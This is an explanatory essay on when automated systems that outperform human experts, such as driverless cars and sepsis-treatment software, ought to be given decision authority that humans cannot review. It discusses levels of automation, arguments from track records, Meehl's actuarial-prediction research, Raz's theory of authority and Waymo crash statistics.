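# Delegating expert decisions to better-performing machines when humans cannot review each one

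## The question and the situations in which it arises

Some automated systems get better average results than specialists at the same job. In some of those jobs, there is no time for a person to check the machine's choice before it takes effect. Should people then let the machine decide? Engineers faced this question in cockpits and control rooms decades ago, and philosophers and lawyers have since asked it about driverless cars and medical software.

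In the first of two invented cases, a car is driving itself down a city street at 50 kilometres an hour. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel, with working pedals. Twenty-five metres ahead, a van pulls out from the kerb and stops across the lane. The car covers about 14 metres a second and needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road, so it has to start braking within about 0.9 seconds. It could instead swerve into the next lane, where a motorcyclist is coming up from behind. The software brakes, although the driver would have swerved.

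The second case allows more time for a decision. A 68-year-old woman has a fever, a racing heart and falling blood pressure two days after bowel surgery. Her doctor suspects sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A treatment program reads her monitors and blood results. The doctor's plan and the program's both include antibiotics, but the doctor wants to give another litre of fluid and see whether her blood pressure recovers, while the program recommends withholding more fluid and starting a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Suppose that competent doctors use both treatments, and that someone has to choose within the hour.

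Suppose also that both machines have good records and neither is malfunctioning. The driving software has had fewer serious crashes per kilometre than the average driver, and patients who got the treatment the program recommended have survived more often than comparable patients of the average doctor. In both cases, two competent judgments conflict and nobody can tell at the time which one is mistaken. *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, a chapter Millar and Kerr first drafted for a 2012 conference on robots and law, concentrates on disagreements of this sort. Overruling a machine is plainly right when anyone can see its error, as when Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, put Toronto in the United States.

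Millar and Kerr call a robot an expert when strong evidence shows that it consistently performs a well-defined set of tasks that have traditionally needed human expertise, with better results on average than the average human expert. An *expert machine* is an automated system that meets this standard. The standard concerns only results, so a machine can meet it without understanding anything or explaining itself well, and Millar and Kerr concede that this is expertise only in a weak sense. On their account, a car becomes an expert driver once its safety record is better than the average driver's by a margin that experts have agreed on beforehand.

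*Delegation* means giving a machine the authority to act without a human first approving that particular decision. A doctor who reads the program's advice and then writes the prescription has not delegated the decision, even if she follows the advice every time. An *override* happens when a human replaces or cancels the machine's decision. The *decision window* is the time between when a decision is needed and when it would come too late, which is nine-tenths of a second for the car and an hour for the patient.

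### Why people cannot check every decision

The usual safeguard against bad machine decisions is for a human to review each one before it takes effect. Review can fail because there is too little time, there are too many decisions, or humans cannot follow the machine's reasoning.

Aviation has a well-studied example of a decision that cannot be delayed even ten seconds for a review. If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating down the runway, the rule is to abort the take-off below a certain speed, which pilots call V1; at or above that speed, the rule is to continue, climb out and make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but Inagaki (2003) explains in *Adaptive Automation* that the pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start pulling back the throttles.

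There can be too many decisions for humans to review each one, even when none is urgent. Carefully reviewing a scientific paper, for example, takes an expert hours. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) therefore proposes that an AI system assess every paper on a fixed set of factors, such as novelty and soundness, and that a human check only as many of those factors as a budget allows. A human could check any one of the AI's assessments but would not have time to check them all.

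In other situations, no reviewer can follow the machine's reasoning. Millar and Kerr give the example of Google's search engine. They write that nobody at the company knows exactly why one page is a better result than another. The pattern of clicks shows which page is better, and the company doesn't require any further explanation.

More time for review would fix the first of the three failures and more reviewers would fix the second, but neither would do much for the third. For example, hiring more safety drivers would not help the man behind the van.

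What follows is mainly about the shortage of time, but the sepsis case shows how the other difficulties can return. An hour is plenty of time for the doctor to form an opinion, read whatever account the program gives of its recommendation, and override it. It may be far too short for testing that account and finding out whether the override is justified. Millar and Kerr point out that a human expert under time pressure may have time to disagree with the machine but not to find out whose reasons are better. They contrast this with cancer treatment, where doctors can often take a machine's recommendation away and examine it.

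### Approving, watching and setting the rules

A human can oversee a machine's decisions in at least three ways. When a program controls a drug pump, for example, a doctor may have to approve each treatment before the pump delivers it. She may instead watch the program adjust the pump and step in if she disagrees. Or she and her colleagues may decide in advance which patients the program can treat, with which drugs and up to what dose, and leave the individual decisions to it.

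The European Union's ethics guidelines for AI call roughly these positions human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by the law firm Kramer Levin, reports that human-in-the-loop means a capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and that this is often impossible and not always desirable. This definition does not require a human to approve each decision. For example, a driver with a foot over the brake has some capability to intervene in every decision the car makes but approves none of them.

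A finer scale is older than any of these terms. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles, and they needed a way to say how much of the work the computer was doing. They distinguished ten levels. In the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992, with the septic patient filled in, the levels run like this:

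1. The computer gives no help, and the doctor does everything.
2. The computer lists every available treatment.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the doctor approves.
6. It gives the doctor a limited time to veto, and then goes ahead.
7. It acts by itself and always informs the doctor afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs her only if she asks.
9. It acts, and informs her only if its own program calls for that.
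10. It decides and acts alone, and takes no account of her.

(The 1978 wording differed at the bottom. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), its lowest levels describe a human who does the whole job up to the point where the computer carries out the decision.)

Inagaki draws the line of human authority between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens without a human's approval, but from level 6 on, the machine can act without it. This violates a principle many cockpit designers hold, that the human operator must always have the final say. Delegation as defined above therefore begins at level 6.

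Level 6 may be an attractive compromise for the patient, because the program could announce the vasopressor, wait twenty minutes for an objection, and still start the drug within the hour. It isn't an option for the car, because the veto period and the machine's response must both fit inside the decision window, and any pause long enough to be useful to the driver would use up the distance in which the car could have stopped. The driver can still press a pedal or grab the wheel once braking has begun, but by then he is interfering with a manoeuvre already under way. In practice, the choice is between level 5 or below, where the brakes come on too late, and level 7 or above.

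Carmakers use a different scale, defined by the engineering body SAE, with six levels from no automation to full automation. According to *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), the middle levels require continuous human supervision, while a car at a higher level handles all the driving in defined situations and hands back control when a human must intervene. Handing back control is sensible when there is time for it, as with roadworks two kilometres ahead, but it would not work for the van.

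One weakness of the ten-level scale is that the same kind of system can be placed at different levels. Combat aircraft can carry a system that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and takes over if the pilot does not respond. Inagaki puts this at level 6, while *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) puts automatic ground-collision avoidance at level 7. Both ratings are defensible, because the pilot can prevent the takeover by acting first, but the system does not need the pilot's approval to take over.

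A single number also combines jobs that a designer can automate separately. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level of automation. Inagaki reports that a US National Research Council committee used this division for air traffic control, favouring heavy automation of the first two jobs but wanting human controllers to keep making most of the decisions. The sepsis program could likewise gather and analyse data entirely by itself but stay at level 4 for treatment.

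The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to placing human control and computer control at opposite ends of a single scale. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) he calls the scale "mind-limiting" and argues that designers should seek high automation and high human control together. The objection has some merit, since a hospital that sets the program's maximum dose and can withdraw the program at short notice has a good deal of control over a machine that acts without approval for each dose. But this control over policy gives the doctor at the bedside no say over a particular dose for a particular patient, and a short decision window removes that say.

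### Acting, overriding and answering

Discussions of "keeping a human in charge" tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: who acts, who may override, and who is accountable for the result.

Who should act can change during a take-off. Inagaki built a mathematical model of the aborted take-off in which the engine sensor can give false alarms, the pilot can misread the situation, and wrong or late decisions cause losses. He compared the expected losses once an alert had sounded and proved that, within the model, neither full automation nor permanent human authority is best. The pilot should decide well below V1, but the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, the best choice depends on the situation. In experiments with Takae and Moray, Inagaki found that better displays alone, such as ones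 showing "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority did.

A person may have the authority to override a machine without being able to use it. Inagaki recounts the crash of an Airbus at Nagoya in 1994, in which the pilot had unintentionally commanded the autopilot to break off the landing and climb. He knew that the autopilot was in that mode and was entitled to overrule it, but he did not follow the right procedure for cancelling the mode. Instead, he pushed the aircraft down towards the runway while the autopilot climbed harder to correct for his push.

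Porter (2021) asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible for a harm that an autonomous system directly causes. The answer may be no one, because people usually blame a person only for what that person could know about and control. If the patient dies on the vasopressor, those who might be responsible include the doctor who let the program proceed, the hospital that installed it and the company that built it. The driver had a brake pedal, so he could formally have intervened, but it would be strange to hold him responsible for failing to use nine-tenths of a second better than software that outperforms him.

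All of these are normative questions about what people ought to do, and measurements alone won't answer them. Inagaki insists that qualitative argument cannot settle who should have authority, and he is right that designers need experiments, simulations and mathematical models. But his own model depends on someone judging how bad it is to abort a take-off unnecessarily compared with taking off with a failed engine. The best-known argument for delegation, Millar and Kerr's claim that the human or machine with the better record should decide, likewise rests on a premise about what evidence obliges people to do.

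The authority is also limited to a defined task, even if the machine is capable of much more. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots had responded at once to a ground warning by applying full thrust, but had forgotten to retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier. Inagaki argues that retracting them automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. Someone could accept that proposal without letting a computer choose the route, or even when to climb.

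The same limit applies to expert machines, because the evidence of their expertise concerns particular tasks. Watson's victory at *Jeopardy!* was good evidence that it could answer quiz questions, but very little evidence that it could help doctors choose cancer drugs, a task IBM later gave it. In the sepsis case, the program has a record of choosing between fluid and vasopressors, but none of judging whether this woman would want to go on to intensive care if the treatment fails.

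## The argument that the better track record should decide

Millar and Kerr's case for delegation, later published in the collection *Robot Law*, combines their definition of an expert machine with a rule about evidence. The rule comes from evidence-based practice, an approach best known from medicine that asks professionals to base their decisions on systematic research. As Millar and Kerr state it, if the best available evidence suggests that an option is the most likely to turn out well, people ought to choose that option. The whole argument runs like this:

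1. By definition, an expert machine has a better track record than the average human expert.
2. People ought to choose the option that the best available evidence favours.
3. Letting the machine decide is one option and letting the human decide is another, and the evidence favours the machine.
4. People therefore ought to let the machine decide, and anyone who refuses owes a justification.

Millar and Kerr compare the choice between a doctor and a better-performing program to a pharmacist's choice between drugs. A pharmacist should recommend acetaminophen (paracetamol) for a high fever over a less effective drug, and would have to justify recommending the weaker one. A hospital would likewise have to justify keeping doctors in charge of a task that a program does better. This conclusion only shifts the burden of proof, and it holds only if other things are equal. But it does give the program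 authority over the decision, so a doctor who weighs the program's recommendation along with her own impressions has not accepted the conclusion.

The comparison with the pharmacist is inexact, because trials of acetaminophen compare drugs, while a track record compares decision-makers and gives the doctor no direct evidence about fluids or vasopressors. Millar and Kerr also quote a definition of evidence-based medicine on which a good decision combines research with the clinician's own expertise. Their argument therefore also depends on the empirical claim that results get worse when a doctor follows her own expertise instead of the program.

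### Four combinations of right and wrong

Millar and Kerr consider the four cases in which a human and a machine can each be right or wrong. When the two agree, it makes no difference who has the authority, because either both are right, or both are wrong and the human looks at least as blameworthy as the machine.

Suppose instead that the program is right about the vasopressor and the doctor is wrong. If the program decides, the patient recovers, and the doctor can justify trusting it because it produces better outcomes than the average doctor. If she decides instead, the patient suffers and she has no comparable justification. Whoever gave her authority over the program will also have to justify that choice.

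Now suppose the program is wrong and the doctor is right. People may find a machine's fatal mistake harder to accept than a doctor's, but Millar and Kerr don't think this justifies giving doctors general authority over a program that makes fewer mistakes. If the doctor overrules the program and saves the patient, they call it *moral luck*, the philosophers' term for cases in which how we judge people morally depends on something outside their control. Before anyone knew the outcome, her override looked just like the overrides that harm patients. The only systematic difference between following her and following the program was the program's better record.

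A natural compromise is to let the program decide but allow people to override clear errors. Millar and Kerr reply that when experts disagree, each tends to think the evidence is clearly on their side, so permission to override in clear cases would cover ordinary disagreements too. They concede that one side is sometimes just mistaken, but such cases are hard to identify at the time.

This is a good reply to someone who relies on a feeling of clarity, but it does not cover every reason for overriding the program. Suppose the doctor has read an old letter, unavailable to the program, saying that this patient once reacted badly to the drug it has chosen. If her override works, she was not just lucky, because she could have explained beforehand why the program was likely to be wrong.

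### Nine out of ten against seven

Late in the chapter, Millar and Kerr imagine a robot that is right in nine cases out of ten and a human who is right in seven. They do not develop the example, but it shows how much a track record implies about disagreements. Take the figures as overall success rates for the program and the doctor. Suppose that there are two possible treatments, exactly one of which is right for each patient. Suppose also that errors are independent, so that the doctor is no more likely to be wrong about the patients the program gets wrong. For 100 patients:

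| Program | Doctor | Calculation | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.9 × 0.7 | 63 |
| right | wrong | 0.9 × 0.3 | 27 |
| wrong | right | 0.1 × 0.7 | 7 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.1 × 0.3 | 3 |

They disagree about 27 + 7 = 34 patients, and the program is right about 27 of them, or 79%. Always following the program gets 90 patients the right treatment. Someone who picked the right side in every disagreement would get 63 + 27 + 7 = 97 right, which is the most that choosing between the two can achieve, because both are wrong about the other three patients. Human review of the program's decisions can therefore get at most seven more patients in 100 the right treatment, and it can cause up to 27 to get the wrong one.

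Real errors are rarely independent, since some patients are hard for everyone. Suppose the program is right about 90 patients in 100 and the doctor about 70, and let *x* be the number about whom the doctor is right and the program wrong. The program is then right and the doctor wrong about *x* + 20. If the doctor shares most of the program's mistakes, *x* might be 2. The program is then right in 22 of 24 disagreements (92%), and even a perfect judge gets only 92 patients right. If the doctor is right about every patient the program gets wrong, *x* is 10, the program is right in 30 of 40 disagreements (75%), and a perfect judge gets all 100 right. However the errors overlap, the program is right in at least three-quarters of the disagreements. The overlap has more effect on how much a good judge could improve on the program, which ranges from zero to ten patients.

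With more than two treatments, the program and the doctor can also disagree when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this adds at most three disagreements, which would lower the share the program gets right to 27 in 37, or 73%.

### Formulas against clinicians

Evidence that a simple procedure can outperform professionals is much older than Watson. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace it to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

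In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction a professional considers the evidence and reaches a conclusion, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines the evidence by a fixed rule. Meehl scored one study for the clinicians, but it contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. In all the others the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians.

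One of these comparisons suggests that the advantage comes from using a fixed rule to combine observations, including useful ones made by the experts themselves. In 1941 Wittman predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, using a 30-item scale that included psychiatrists' impressions of a patient's character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists' conference. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.

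Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled the research on health and human behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinical prediction. According to Grove and Meehl, the search covered work published in English since the 1920s and produced 136 studies. In most of them the clinicians had all the formula's information plus more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. A method won a study if its lead was equivalent to at least 60% correct predictions against 50%. The formula won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8, and 64 were about even. Training and experience made little or no difference, and the clinicians' eight wins had nothing obvious in common.

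These results count against professionals who think that experience, or a longer look at the patient, entitles them to overrule a formula. They are weaker support for delegation, because nearly half the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper, but an expert machine has to get better results than the human. People can also make most of these predictions, such as who will violate parole or succeed in training, without time pressure.

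### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known exception. A sociologist's equation predicts with probability 0.84 that Professor X will go to the cinema on Friday night. If the sociologist then learns that X broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, nobody would keep the equation's estimate.

Clinicians have used this story to defend overruling a formula whenever a patient seems special. Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians and the formula have the same success rate where they agree, so clinicians would beat the formula overall if they were usually right when they departed from it. Since the studies show that clinicians don't beat it, Grove and Meehl conclude that these departures tend to be wrong. This reasoning holds for the studies in which the formula did better. For the 64 near-ties, it implies only that clinicians were right in about half their departures.

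The hip cast differs from most clinical hunches because anyone can confirm it is there and everyone knows it tends to keep people at home. But Grove and Meehl saw that their calculation combines two kinds of disagreement. Many disagreements arise because clinicians weigh the same facts badly or inconsistently, and these could hide the benefit of a smaller number of overrides based on facts as decisive as a broken leg. Forbidding all overrides could then make clinicians' results worse. Grove and Meehl recommended a high threshold for overruling the formula, though in 1996 they knew of no study that addressed the question.

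When the program is right nine times out of ten and the doctor seven, the threshold for useful overrides might be high. Suppose the doctor overrides the program only when she feels certain, which happens in 6 of the 7 disagreements where she is right and 9 of the 27 where she is wrong. That would be impressive self-knowledge, but her 15 overrides would reduce the number of patients who get the right treatment from 90 to 87 out of 100. For her overrides to help, whatever prompts them has to be almost four times (27 ÷ 7) as likely to occur in a disagreement where she is right as in one where she is wrong. A feeling of certainty may never be that reliable, but a documented drug reaction easily could be.

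### Raz's theory of authority

Millar and Kerr move quickly from the claim that a machine gets better results to the claim that it should have authority over the decision. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority could support that step. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that authorities earn their position by helping people do what they already have reason to do. Its main test is the *normal justification thesis*, under which one party normally has authority over another if the second would probably follow the reasons that apply to them better by accepting the first's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, brings the thesis into the discussion of AI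 in government.

Raz also holds that an authority's directive *pre-empts*, or replaces, some of a person's own reasons. Suppose the program has already used the patient's falling blood pressure to reach its recommendation. If the doctor then weighs her own reading of the blood pressure against that recommendation, she counts the same fact twice. She would not be double-counting the old letter about the drug reaction, because the program never had it. Following the program only some of the time can also reduce accuracy. If she followed it in a random half of the 34 disagreements and her own judgment in the other half, she would get 80 patients right on average instead of 90.

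Other parts of the theory limit what a machine could have authority over. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) explains that people must be able to identify what a directive requires without weighing the reasons again. An instruction to start a named drug at a stated dose meets this condition, but adding "if the benefits outweigh the risks" would break it. People must also be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate, a condition that Placani examines and criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The driver cannot investigate his car's safety record while a van blocks the lane, so somebody has to establish it before the journey. Raz also exempts matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, which may include whether the woman with sepsis goes to intensive care.

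Darwall (2011) objects to the thesis in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, where he argues that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority. A man might manage his money better by obeying his neighbour, for example, but that gives her no right to order him about. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, rejects the thesis both as a reason for individuals to accept an authority and as a test of whether a state is legitimate.

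Darwall's objection is stronger against Raz's account of authority than against delegation. A hospital already has authority over how its staff work, so it can tell a doctor to leave certain decisions to a sepsis program because patients do better that way. It can do this without showing that the program itself has a right to the doctor's obedience.

### Whether a machine can be an authority

Raz was mainly concerned with action. As McMyler explains, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended pre-emption to belief, so that an authority's belief can replace other people's own reasons for or against believing the same thing. Patients already defer to doctors in roughly this way. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes such trust as legitimate because clinicians' training and experience generally put them in a better position to recommend treatment. If a program is in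 an even better position, the same reasoning seems to favour deferring to the program.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) agrees that some AI systems could be authorities on what to believe, because he thinks reliability matters more than whether a system has beliefs. But he denies that their outputs should replace the user's reasons. Users may wrongly assume that a machine with a good record has considered everything they know. A human expert's hesitation can warn listeners of a possible mistake, but a machine may give no such warning. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict is also left without any reasoning.

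Lange recommends that users treat the system's output as a weighty reason alongside their own. They should defer by default, except when the question lies outside the system's tested domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees, or they have evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The worked example shows when replacing one's own reasons with the program's verdict leads to a different decision from adding the verdict to them. A doctor who lets the verdict replace her own opinion will be 90% confident in it. If she counts her contrary opinion as evidence, she will be 79% confident, which is the better estimate. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, she should follow the program either way. But suppose that giving a vasopressor wrongly does five times as much harm as withholding it wrongly. Suppose also that the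 program ignores this difference and recommends whichever treatment is more likely to be right. She should then give the drug only if the chance that it is right exceeds five in six, or 83%. If the program recommends the drug, she would give it at 90% confidence but not at 79%. Lange is right that full replacement can throw away useful information, at least when there is time to use it.

A doctor who is right seven times in ten is not "comparably reliable", so on Lange's view her disagreement alone would not suspend deference to the machine. The agreement of several doctors might, because a machine that outperforms the average expert can still be less reliable than a few experts who agree. If three doctors with that record made independent errors and all reached the same conclusion, contrary to the machine's, they would be right about 59% of the time.

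In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine object that AI systems lack the intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They propose that a human who successfully makes such a system her own forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori reply to another critic, Boisseau, that the comparison between AI and experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust.

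Majszak and Sartori's modest claim is enough for the argument from results, because a program is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements whatever abilities it lacks. The hybrid plausibly describes a doctor who has worked with the program for years and has an hour to think, but it doesn't help a driver who has only nine-tenths of a second.

### From the average to the case at hand

Some clinicians argue that because a track record is an average over many cases, it is irrelevant to the individual patient in front of them. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose between two six-chamber revolvers. One has one live round, and the other has five. The prisoner will pull the trigger only once, but he would be foolish to think that it doesn't matter which revolver he picks.

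The harder problem is that every patient belongs to many groups. Grove and Meehl illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. Statistics for white men aged 75 give one figure. His damaged heart valve raises it, and his daily five-mile walk lowers it. Each figure is correct for its group. In the same way, a program could be right about 90% of all septic patients but only 40% of those with a rare complication. If patients with the complication make up 5% of the total and doctors are right about 70% of them, leaving them to the doctors raises the overall success rate from 90% to 91.5%.

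A better average record therefore justifies following the machine in a particular case only if nothing known about that case marks it as an exception. To mark an exception, a fact must be well established, there must be good reason to think it makes the machine's choice worse, and the machine must not have already taken it into account. The letter about the drug reaction meets these conditions. The doctor's impression that the patient "looks dry" probably doesn't, because the program has the blood results and nobody has checked whether her impressions improve on them.

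A person also has to think of the fact while it can still change the decision. If a garage fitted the wrong tyres this morning, the car may need more than 12 metres to stop, and a driver who knows about the tyres has information that the software lacks. He has no time to use it once the van pulls out, but he could have decided before setting off not to let the car drive itself.

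## What "better than the average expert" shows and leaves out

A driver deciding before setting off whether to let the car drive itself needs its record, but that record can mislead him even if every number in it is correct. Anyone who claims that a machine outperforms experts has to specify the task, the outcome, the comparison group, the conditions and the uncertainty. "The software drives more safely than people" specifies almost none of these. A more useful claim, which is true of one company's cars, is that they had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the average local driver on surface streets in five American urban areas without much snow. This does not show how they would do on a motorway, in Oslo, or against a sober, attentive driver.

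### Driverless cars against human drivers

The most detailed record belongs to Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo counts every crash that fits its outcome categories, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes in which someone reported an injury, the main types compare as follows:

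| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, there were 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8 (the exact 95% Poisson interval), so if the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%.

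An earlier version of this comparison went through peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The cars were not significantly worse than people in any of its eleven crash groups.

Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as expected from human drivers, but these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Someone who saw only the shares might think the cars were bad at avoiding rear-end crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the American operators that report crashes, including those that publish no mileage, and acknowledges that this method cannot measure rates.

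Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own count. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each reported crash from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. Operators of driverless cars must report even scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported, and they included doubtful cases. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

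In the IIHS count, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference.

Two of the results look worse for the cars than for human drivers, but both rest on very few crashes. In Austin, the cars' crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three. The interval for the cyclist figure runs from 62% fewer crashes to almost four times as many, which is compatible with both Waymo's later figure of 86% fewer and a serious problem.

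The choice of human benchmark affects how much safer Waymo's cars appear. In San Francisco, human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. Waymo adds an allowance for injury crashes unreported to the police, which raises its figure by about half. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving, while IIHS used the whole urban area. Both methods are reasonable, and they put the cars' injury-crash rate in the city below that of human drivers by 76% on the IIHS figures and 90% on Waymo's.

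The outcome measure needs the same care, because nobody was in the car in nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes, so there was no passenger to injure. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias that may still be a real benefit to the public. Airbag deployment is a partial check, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed was also 82% lower.

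Waymo's safety results apply only to Waymo, so they do not show that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared operators in San Francisco and found that driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its service, had a higher crash rate than Waymo's.

### Proving that something rare is rarer

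Deaths are the outcome people most want to know about, but they are the hardest to measure because they are so rare. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, statisticians can use the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound on its probability at about 3/*n*.

The derivation is short. Suppose each mile carries the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash, independently of the others. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

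(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A sepsis program that has treated 300 patients without a death could still have a death rate of 1%.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans then suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. When RAND published the report, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Driving that far without a death rules out only a death rate more than 200 times the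 human one.

Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because it assumes the cars kill nobody. Cars that cause half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would be expected to kill 1.5 people over that distance, and would have only a 22% chance of killing nobody. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the automated cars about 44, a gap only slightly larger than chance would often produce. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies used the bell-shaped normal distribution for such estimates, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism is fair for tests that end after two or three deaths, but the approximation is quite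 good at 44.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly RAND's distance, but the company still publishes no separate comparison for deaths, saying it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. For example, Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles covered by the IIHS data, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

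Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so researchers can already draw conclusions about them. They still have to infer that a machine that prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths. That inference is plausible for cars. A similar inference would be weaker for a sepsis program that raised blood pressure, because a treatment can improve a measurement without helping the patient survive.

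### Programs against doctors

Most comparisons of AI with doctors concern diagnosis, and the doctors usually work from written cases. In a Harvard-led study, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the real records of fewer than 80 patients from a Boston emergency department. The study first circulated in 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* and was published in 2026. The model and two senior physicians received the same text for each patient, first what was available at triage, then after a doctor's first assessment, and then at admission. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing which came from the model.

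At triage, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it about two-thirds of the time, while the two physicians did so about half the time. Its lead shrank as more information was added to the records. With so few patients, the model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The study was also retrospective, so nobody acted on the answers, and the physicians could not see the patient or ask questions, which is a large part of emergency doctors' work.

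*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, reported a much wider gap in simulated cases. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the solver asks questions and orders tests. Their best system diagnosed 85.5% correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors were mostly general practitioners, who would normally send such patients to a specialist, and they were not allowed to use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues. The result is good evidence that the system can solve hard puzzles, but poor evidence about how many patients a hospital would misdiagnose without it.

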